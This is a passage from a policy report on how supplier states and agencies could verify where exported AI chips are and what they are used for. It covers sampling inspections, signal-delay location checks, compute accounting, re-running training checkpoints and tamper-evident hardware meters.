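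The planned law would make data centres disclose their locations, operators and largest customers, as well as their GPU imports and power use. The government expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027. It would cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That is enough for a supplier that wants to find its own chips, but, like the safeguards at Tarapur, the law would leave the country's other chips unchecked.

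Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the minister did not say whether operators must disclose serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites. If inspectors cannot check serial numbers, an operator that has sold 2,000 of its 10,000 chips could pass a count by borrowing 2,000 from a neighbour for the day.

An inspector can estimate the number of chips at a site only roughly from its power use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so 7 megawatts could supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. Chips also often draw less than their rating, and the metered total includes cooling, storage and network equipment. But an inspector could still detect a large discrepancy. If a company had imported 50,000 B200s and its site used only 10 megawatts, it could not be running most of them there.

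### Counting chips at the site

Inspectors first need a plan of the site's racks and a list of serial numbers for every chip that should be there. BIS does not routinely have such a list. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings give BIS only the buyers and the total quantities shipped. The 2024 data centre scheme, since withdrawn, required operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and a three-party agreement could require the same.

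The inspectors then choose serial numbers at random and ask the staff to show them those chips. If a share *f* of a large stock is missing and the inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance. A good rule of thumb for 95% is to divide 3 by the missing share, so the sample has to be ten times as large if only 0.1% are missing. The numbers are slightly lower for a limited stock, such as the 35,000 GB300s that G42 and Humain may each buy:

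| Missing from 35,000 chips | Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 10% | 29 |
| 350 | 1% | 297 |
| 35 | 0.1% | about 2,870 |
| 10 | 0.03% | about 9,060 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 33,250 |

Sampling can therefore detect large losses with relatively few checks, but it is impractical for detecting every loss. Missing small losses is probably acceptable, because 35 chips are of little use for training a leading model. But the agency has to decide how many missing chips matter across a whole country. If that number is 350 and the country has 350,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000.

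In the Megaspeed case, about 37% of the imported chips appeared to be missing. Seven serial numbers, chosen at random from a complete list of the imported chips, would have had a better than 95% chance of including a missing one. A larger sample would have added very little. The complete list and the ability to recognise a replica would have been much more useful.

The formula assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is not the one on the list. If 1% of the chips have been replaced with replicas and inspectors recognise only one replica in ten, they need about 3,000 checks instead of 300. If every replica passes the test, no sample size will reveal the missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and examining its labels for tampering. Cryptographic attestation is a stronger test, because a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key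 stored inside it, and that key is much harder to extract than a sticker is to copy.

Inspectors must also spread their sample across the racks, though checking whole racks would be more convenient. If a smuggler has removed five of 486 racks, each holding 72 chips, inspectors who check five whole racks at random, or 360 chips, have only about a 5% chance of picking a missing one. Picking 360 chips individually at random from all the racks would give them a better than 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

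Surprise matters as much as sample size, since both of the alleged tricks with serial numbers depended on advance warning. An operator with several sites could also move the same chips between them ahead of the inspectors, so inspectors would have to visit the sites at the same time or seal the racks they had checked. A seal shows that someone has opened a rack but does not prevent it. Data centre staff need to open racks for repairs, so the agency would need a procedure for replacing broken seals, perhaps with a camera recording the work.

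Repeat visits can replace one large inspection. If 1% of chips are missing, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one missing, and three such visits give a 95% chance. Spreading the three visits over a year can also detect losses that occur after the first. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections highly effective but too expensive for routine use. That assessment may be too pessimistic for the largest sites. At an assumed five minutes a chip, checking a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, or about a day and a half for two inspectors.

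### Video checks and returned chips

Inspectors can do some of this work remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras that confirm their own identity cryptographically, each in view of another camera that would record any tampering. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. This video tour is cheaper than sending an inspector, but AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium in effectiveness.

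Avellar and Grunewald give another idea, random return requests, a high rating. The agency would choose a few serial numbers and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. They propose using US embassies and consulates, but an international agency could use its own premises. A smuggler might fly one chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in that time, but probably not thirty.

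Proponents argue that asking a data centre to return chips for inspection would hardly disturb it, because staff already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 GPUs found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or roughly 160 chips a year in a stock of 35,000. Requesting 29 chips, enough to detect a 10% loss, would raise that number by less than a fifth, while requesting 297 would nearly triple it. Return requests are therefore best for finding large losses at sites that inspectors seldom visit. They also require a registry of every chip and its owner, secure storage, and staff who can recognise a replica.

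### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help to prove where it is, using the same secret key that proves its identity:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance between the server and the chip:

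d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here *t* is the total time, *p* is the shortest time the chip could take to produce its signature, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The formula halves the result because the signal travels both ways. In optical fibre, *v* is about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 6 milliseconds. Setting *p* to zero, the cautious choice, puts the chip at most 200,000 × 0.006 / 2, or 600 kilometres, away. A reply from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 6-millisecond reply would put the chip within 900 kilometres. Subtracting 2 milliseconds for the signature would reduce the fibre limit to 400 kilometres, but that limit would be too low if the operator had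 found a way to sign faster.

Most errors make the chip seem further away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, data waits in queues, and a busy chip may answer late. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A slow reply fails to show that the chip is nearby, but it is not evidence that the chip is in China.

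Other errors can make a chip seem closer than it is. If the system estimates distance from typical internet speeds, an operator can use a fast private line to make the distance seem shorter. Basing the estimate on the highest possible signal speed removes this problem, but it does not protect against someone who takes control of the server and reports false times, or who extracts a chip's key and lets another machine near the server answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a dense network of servers near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a declared site.

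The method can distinguish Malaysia from China but cannot tell two data centres in Johor apart. It is less useful close to a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip replied within 1.5 milliseconds. Chips in transit, in a warehouse or switched off cannot reply, so an agreement would have to say how long a chip may go without replying before the operator must explain.

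Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, which shows that the method can work on existing chips but not that it can withstand a determined smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at the higher figure and with only 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $125 per chip a year, a tiny fraction of the purchase price.

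### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA already offers software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that reports the location of its GPUs. The customer installs it, and it sends data about each GPU to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Participation was voluntary when NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025, so Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

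NVIDIA has since made the software harder to refuse. It reportedly began requiring South-East Asian companies that wanted official partner status to use it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also make physical checks after delivery. The company has not announced any penalties for refusing, and according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it has not given a start date or explained how it will verify location during audits. The software works on H100-generation chips but offers cryptographic attestation only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

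A smuggler in China has no reason to install the software, but if a customer bought 10,000 GPUs and only 8,000 report, NVIDIA knows which serial numbers to ask about. The weakness for a three-party agreement is that the data goes to NVIDIA, a US company that sells the chips and has to satisfy US regulators. A recipient might not trust NVIDIA's account, and an agency could not check it independently without its own servers or direct access to the signed replies.

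### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a way of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December the last of the leading lawmakers involved agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At that point the Act was not yet law, and the final text had not appeared.

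The committee's version does not require electronic tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year to impose its choice. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Secretary could also waive some requirements that might harm US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

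Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but quotes the bill and points out that its "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. Stronger mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to study them and another two to require them. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without this record, inspectors would have no complete list to sample from.

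The duty to report may be the most useful part for an international agreement. Within a year of enactment, a separate rule would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that does not respond would then have to be reported even if nobody could prove smuggling.

The US chip industry's trade association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it now requires customers to use software that can track location. The objection is weak in any case, because the bill allows physical inspections as an alternative.

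### Evidence from outside the site

An agency would also want evidence that does not come from the operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat and that power consumption roughly indicates how much computing a site does. Neither can identify the chips, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm about AI training. Such evidence is most useful for finding undeclared buildings or showing that a declared building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds. In the Super Micro case, comparing the buyer's orders with its space and power supply might have raised doubts before most of the servers shipped.

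Customs records can point to a smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, because exporters would have to hide the chips from officials outside China, but selling them inside China is not illegal. However, countries also classify goods differently, and many servers contain no AI chips.

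Tracing individual shipments is much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit, traced $13.4 million of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That is well under 1% of the gap in the customs data. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

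### What each method requires

| Method | Supplier state | Recipient state | Manufacturer | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Export records with serial numbers | Entry at short notice | Help in recognising replicas | High per visit, mostly staff | Movement between visits |
| Live video | Records to compare with the images | Permission for cameras or guided tours | Little | Lower than a visit | Staged or AI-generated images |
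| Return requests | A registry of chips and owners | A legal duty on owners to hand over chips | Serial-number data | Staff, storage and spare chips | Small losses |
| Signal delay | A rule requiring the software | Permission for servers and network access | Secure keys and chip software | Up to about $12.5 million a year, plus development | Silent chips and exact addresses |
| Power, satellite and customs data | Export data | Meter readings and customs data | Little | Probably low | Number and identity of chips |

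The recipient gives up the most in an inspection, because outsiders enter its building. Signal-delay checks put most of the burden on the manufacturer, which makes them a good first check for the thousands of smaller buyers that inspectors could never visit. The largest sites could have both signal-delay checks and inspections.

None of these methods can identify who is using a chip. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet have details of the Chinese customers. Even a data centre's owner may not know who they are if it only provides space and power to the company that owns the chips.

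## Can an inspector confirm what exported chips are used for?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector without special tools can learn essentially nothing about a computer's computations, even when standing in the same room. For now, the best evidence comes from ordinary business records, which show who paid for which chips and for how long. Technical methods could reveal much more, but most still need years of work.

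### Turning conditions into checkable claims

A condition such as "civil use only" is as open to dispute as India's promise of peaceful use. The parties need a claim that is either true or false, preferably with a number and a period, and they need to know which data would settle it. For example:

| Condition | Checkable claim | Data that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No large-scale access for restricted companies | No customer with a parent company in a listed country had more than 12,000,000 TPP at any time this quarter | Ownership records, and logs of which chips each customer had |
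| No very large training without permission | No training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip-hours for each job, chip speed and utilisation |
| Recommender systems only | Every job above a set size ranked products or posts | Customer declarations, the programs, and samples of their output |
| Only approved training | Each run used the agreed code and data | Saved copies of the model, and re-runs of parts of the training |
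| Only tested models in service | The model that answers customers is the one that passed the agreed tests | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and the test results |

The claims about approved training and tested models follow examples in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building verification tools, so it stands to gain from demand for them. Amodo notes that some tools can test several claims while others can test only one, which is a good reason to agree on the claims before buying equipment.

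A limit on speed, such as 12,000,000 TPP, and a limit on total computation can give opposite results. A customer that rented 35,000 GB300s for one hour would have 175 times the speed allowed, but at 40% utilisation it could perform only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

Some conditions are hard to express as limits on computation. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a limit would not show that the limit addresses the danger. The study, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, therefore concentrates on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. For smaller jobs, an agency would have to rely mainly on checking the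 customer.

#### Three approaches in a US-China paper

Chinese and Western researchers have considered the same problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, examine how governments could turn their goals for AI into concrete claims, and discuss three complementary ways of verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods for checking exported chips fit roughly under these names:

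- Oversight relies on people and institutions. Auditors examine customer files and bills, and inspectors interview staff.
- Proof relies on evidence that someone else can test, such as a piece of a training run that gives the same result when a verifier repeats it.
- Infrastructure means equipment in the data centre that measures or limits the work, including network devices and the chips themselves.

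Some methods fit two of these categories. A power meter is infrastructure, for instance, but an auditor may use its readings to check a bill. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will require more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. For exported chips, oversight is the closest to being ready.

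### Who the customers are

Exporters of AI chips make "know your customer" checks similar to those required of banks. These usually cover a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add its subsidiaries, directors, large shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), as well as the addresses where the chips will run. The exporter would then compare these names with US lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can search company filings in bulk, but it may miss an owner if its data is incomplete or out of date.

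The check works best before a sale. A company that passes may later change owners, so an agency would need either to repeat the check at fixed intervals or to require companies to report changes of ownership.

An auditor does not need to repeat all of these checks to test whether a seller is making them. The auditor can compare the seller's customer files with its shipping records and look for large customers that have no file. Avellar and Grunewald suggest automating this comparison and having officials review the cases it flags. They also propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, since no accreditation system for them exists yet.

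Another check compares the customer's declared use with its actual business. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents enough chips to train a large language model should be questioned. The evidence comes from company registers, annual reports and financial statements. These are hard to obtain in some countries, so Avellar and Grunewald think auditors with local expertise should do the checking. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can use a company whose declared business would explain the demand. The method is probably most useful for choosing which customers to examine more closely.

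### What the bills show

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, how many, for how long, and often how the chips connect to each other. They need this information to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari therefore classes billing and usage data as deployable now. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, and a company that trains models in its own data centre has no billing records for that work. An agreement would have to require such companies to keep equivalent records.

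Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that uses these records. The cloud company calculates the FLOP of each job from the number of chips, their speed, the running time and utilisation. It adds up each customer's jobs, checks that the total for all customers agrees with the chip-hours it billed (one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour), and reports twice a year. If the company has not measured utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate one from power use.

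A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days is billed for 2.88 million chip-hours. That amounts to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if utilisation is 40%, but 2.1 × 10²⁴ at 20% and 6.2 × 10²⁴ at 60%. The bill is therefore much better evidence of chip-hours than of FLOP. If the limit is in FLOP, the agency should calculate the total at the highest plausible utilisation and ask for measurements only when that total exceeds the limit.

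A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers need to share very little to detect divided work. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a limit, without seeing the customer's data or code. A recipient government or an agency could add up the counts from every provider if they all identify the same customer in the same way.

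G42 in Abu Dhabi is developing its own assurance framework to make the use of its computing power more transparent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks on use could support this framework. An outside body would still need to be able to test G42's records, because the company has an interest in a favourable result.

#### Asking the staff

People who work at a data centre often know things that do not appear in its records. A large training run involves engineers, managers and technicians, and any of them might report a violation or contradict the official account in an interview. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as fairly simple and ready to use, and would limit them to confidential reports on a narrow set of questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective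 for verifying many kinds of claim.

How well staff reporting works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to those who ordered it. It is probably more promising at a commercial cloud company with international staff than at a military site. In either case, staff need a safe place to report and protection under the recipient's law.

### Recognising training from power and network data

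An inspector may be able to tell what kind of work a cluster is doing without reading the customer's files. AI training tends to keep many chips busy for a long time while they exchange data in regular patterns. A program called a classifier can learn these patterns from jobs whose type is already known, and then label new ones.

Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Some measurements, such as power use and network traffic, came from the whole cluster, while others, such as how busy the processor and its memory were, came from individual machines. Nobody involved was trying to disguise a job. According to Ansari, researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers' accuracy against deliberate evasion, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

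A classifier with 95% accuracy may also produce mostly false flags if few of a site's jobs are AI training. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs in a quarter, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The agency could reduce the number of false flags by ignoring small jobs, since only large ones could breach a limit on training compute.

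Even a perfect classifier could only recognise training, and could not tell whether it was permitted, so it would add little at a site where permitted and forbidden training look alike. It would be much more useful at a site that the recipient had declared to be for inference only, meaning that the chips only run finished models, because any sustained training there would need an explanation.

Power data alone gives only a rough indication of what chips are used for. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 1.5% of the load at a 10-megawatt site, where ordinary variation could easily hide it. Today's largest training runs use far more power and are easier to notice, but climate simulations and other scientific work can also use a lot of power for weeks. Scher and Thiergart think it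 would be difficult to classify workloads from power use if a state wanted to cheat. They are more hopeful if inspectors could look at the code temporarily, because the inspectors would then have correctly labelled examples from the same site.

### A compute account for 35,000 chips

An agency can ask the operator to account for all its chip-hours instead of trying to recognise each job from outside. The operator declares every job, the agency checks the declarations, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This resembles the calculation of unaccounted-for nuclear material, but uses chip-hours instead of kilograms.

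Take a declared cluster of 35,000 GB300s over a quarter of 90 days. It has 35,000 × 90 × 24, or 75.6 million, chip-hours. At the dense 16-bit speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, each chip-hour can supply

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training.

The jobs in this account are invented:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One declared training run: 12,000 chips for 60 days | 17.3 | 23% |
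| Inference: 15,000 chips all quarter | 32.4 | 43% |
| Smaller jobs for other customers | 14.5 | 19% |
| Repairs and recorded idle time | 7.6 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 3.8 | 5% |
| Total | 75.6 | 100% |

The unexplained 3.8 million chip-hours could supply 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A gap of 5% could therefore hide the training of a model above that threshold, though not quite one the size of GPT-4.

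In general, the smallest share of the account that could hide a run is the size of the run divided by the training the whole cluster could do in the period. For this cluster:

| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours needed (millions) | Share of the quarter at 40% utilisation | Share at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (750 H100s for 90 days) | 0.64 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 2.8 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
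| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 5.6 | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 | 37% | 24% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (possible frontier run, late 2026) | 278 | More than the whole quarter | More than the whole quarter |

If the agreement is only meant to prevent secret frontier training, even a rather poor account of how this site's chips were used would be adequate for one quarter. But to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator must explain more than 96% of its chip-hours, or nearly 98% if the hidden run could reach 60% utilisation. Larger clusters need a more complete account. With 100,000 of these chips, an unexplained 1.3% of chip-hours would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run at 40% utilisation.

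The agency also has to add up the unexplained remainder from each quarter, because a developer can pause a training run and continue it later. If 5% stays unexplained for four quarters, the total is 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Remainders at different sites may add up too, since developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres.

Numerical precision matters even more than utilisation. A GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so the same 5% would give a developer who could train entirely at 4 bits about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement should therefore set the permitted remainder in chip-hours and require it to be reviewed when training methods improve.

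The timing of the missing hours can show how serious they are. The 3.8 million chip-hours could be 1,760 chips running all quarter, or every chip in the cluster idle for about four and a half days in short gaps between jobs. A block of connected chips running continuously is far more useful for secret training than thousands of scattered gaps of idle time, so the operator should log which chips were free and when.

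Some differences have an innocent explanation. Developers often make chips repeat part of a calculation to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the training strictly requires. If a run needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the chips do a third more, a simple count would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP too high. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to account for such duplication. Failed runs that the developer had to restart also use chip-hours without producing a model, and the operator should list them.

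The more serious problem is that a declared entry may be false. In the example, the inference entry is more than eight times as large as the unexplained remainder. If a tenth of the inference entry were really training, that would supply another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that the declared work was as described from checking that there was no undeclared work. The account helps only with undeclared work at known data centres. Location checks address hidden data centres.

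### Repeating parts of a training run

A verifier can test a declared training run by doing some of it again. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The check would work roughly like this:

1. The developer records a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint as it is made, so that nobody can change it later without the change showing.
2. After the run, the verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
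3. For each interval, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the declared training steps with the declared code and data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the interval.

If they match closely, the developer probably did what it declared in that interval. An exact match may be unrealistic to require, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculation in a different order. The parties would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

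The sampling formula for missing chips applies here too. If 10% of the intervals were not as declared, checking 29 intervals would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of the misdeclared ones. The declared run in the example used about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 29 would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three weeks on 1,000 GB300s at 40% utilisation. With 10,000 intervals, repeating 29 would take about two days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may fill terabytes.

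The verifier needs the model's weights and training data to do any of this, so the developer has to trust the computer that runs the checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that all the parties consider secure, but admit that this would be difficult to arrange. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code or data designed to make a false run pass the test is an unsolved technical problem. Until researchers make progress on it, a successful re-run is good evidence about an honest or careless developer, but weaker evidence about a state with time to prepare.

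### Equipment that limits or records the work

A data centre could have equipment that makes certain uses impractical. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else.

The method works because training one model across several groups of chips takes far more communication than inference does. The groups have to exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each of the model's weights should change. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of gradients at 16 bits each is 200 gigabytes, while a text answer is a few kilobytes. Over a link of one megabyte per second, a group of chips could send hundreds of answers a second but would need more than two days to send one set of gradients.

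A group of 128 GB300s by itself could do about 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a tenth of the EU threshold. Inspectors would have to check the cables and monitor the site, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The method suits a recipient that wants chips mainly to run finished models, though the permitted speed would need review as developers learn to train with less communication.

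#### Recording devices on the network

Large training runs depend on a constant flow of data between chips, which a device called a network tap can copy for analysis. Baker and colleagues propose taps that both sides have examined, with a secure computer that compares the traffic with the declared job. Operators could add taps to chips they already own instead of waiting years for new chips to replace them.

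Tapping the network traffic is probably easier than proving from it that a cluster ran only the declared job, which Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem. The strongest versions of this check would also need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

Power meters and similar sensors provide a separate way to estimate the total work done, without relying on the operator's logs. The work in the declared jobs should add up to this estimate. The method requires predicting how much power an efficiently run job should use on a particular cluster, which is another open problem.

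#### Chips that measure themselves

The chip itself is the best place to record how it is used, because every operation takes place there. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because they were designed for finding faults and an operator can access them through the chip's control software.

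A purpose-built meter for computation could be quite small. Ansari describes James Petrie's proposal for security blocks that count down a licensed allowance of computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor monitors the instructions and data going to and from the chip. It could compare the chip's memory contents with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

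Other estimates are much longer. Ansari cites one in which leading firms take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and it takes another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, that would mean roughly 2032 to 2034, when most of the chips now being exported will be out of date. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware methods can work between states. Some expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others say it is impossible.

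These experts may partly be answering different questions. A device that discourages a cloud company from cheating is much easier to build than one that withstands a state's best engineers. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, even under pessimistic assumptions, that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. Chips already in place will mostly need records, inspections and equipment that operators can add later.

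### Checking without learning secrets

The operator must often protect the data that would confirm a claim. A leading model's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, customers expect their files to stay private, and a government may use the same data centre for sensitive work. The recipient might also worry that inspectors would pass what they learn to the supplier state or its companies.

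The simplest way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. An agency that enforces a limit on chip-hours needs each customer's total, but not the customer's programs. It can withhold the customers' names from the supplier and report only whether everyone stayed within the limit. The 1963 safeguards agreement with Japan restricted the nuclear agency in a similar way. But even totals can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategically important information.

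The parties could use confidential computing to check claims about the model itself. A chip with this feature shields the program and its data from others, including the machine's owner, and can issue a signed statement identifying the program it ran. Suppose a developer has to show that its model passed a set of dangerous-capability tests. The developer supplies the model and the agency supplies the questions. Both have read the program that will run the test, but neither can see the other's input, and the machine releases only the score.

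The developer can also publish a fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The machines that later serve customers can show that their loaded model has the same fingerprint. Outsiders do not have to see the weights and cannot rebuild them from the fingerprint.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing is already usable on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work on NVIDIA's Hopper chips (which include the H100) and the newer Blackwell chips. According to an article in Lawfare, which cites a pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, it is probably good enough to begin with. All three took part willingly, so the pilot is more relevant to a cooperative company than to a rival state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand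 everything a state could do.

For the most sensitive work, the Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. A verifier could repeat parts of a training run there, and the agency could take away the result while the weights stayed inside. Such a centre would be expensive, but one could serve several recipients.

### Instruments that both sides can trust

A measuring device is useful only if both the supplier and the recipient trust it, because a side that doesn't can dismiss any reading it dislikes. The supplier may suspect that the operator has tampered with the device, while the recipient may suspect that it contains a hidden way to copy secrets or switch off the chips.

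A recipient that distrusts NVIDIA's tracking data would have the same doubts about measurements made by the exported chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe several ways to address this in *Part III* of a series on FlexHEG devices. The parties could examine an existing design together, preferably an open one, or develop a new one in which each side has to justify every choice. They could also build two security processors, one from each side, that must agree before anything proceeds. A hidden weakness in one would then be of little use unless the other had it too.

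Using two processors instead of one adds cost, and Aarne and Petrie suppose, as an illustration, that the extra security might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They think outsiders can check software and processor designs more easily than physical enclosures, which may need closer cooperation from the start.

Someone could deliberately add a flaw to a well-designed device during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose joint supervision of production and detailed tests on about one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. The chance of testing at least one compromised device would be about 10% if a batch contained 100 of them, 63% if it contained 1,000, and 95% if it contained 3,000. Random tests would thus protect fairly well against large-scale cheating, which would need many compromised devices, but poorly against the theft of a model, which might need only one. An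 operator would still need strong security of its own around the model's weights.

Ansari argues that the devices should at least show tampering reliably, as a seal does. If the seal on a power meter were broken, the agency would know from what date it could no longer rely on the readings, though not what the chips had done.

The recipient may also fear a hidden off-switch. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A meter that can only measure would be much easier to accept for a recipient whose banks or hospitals depend on foreign chips.

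## What must a recipient state consent to, and why would it?

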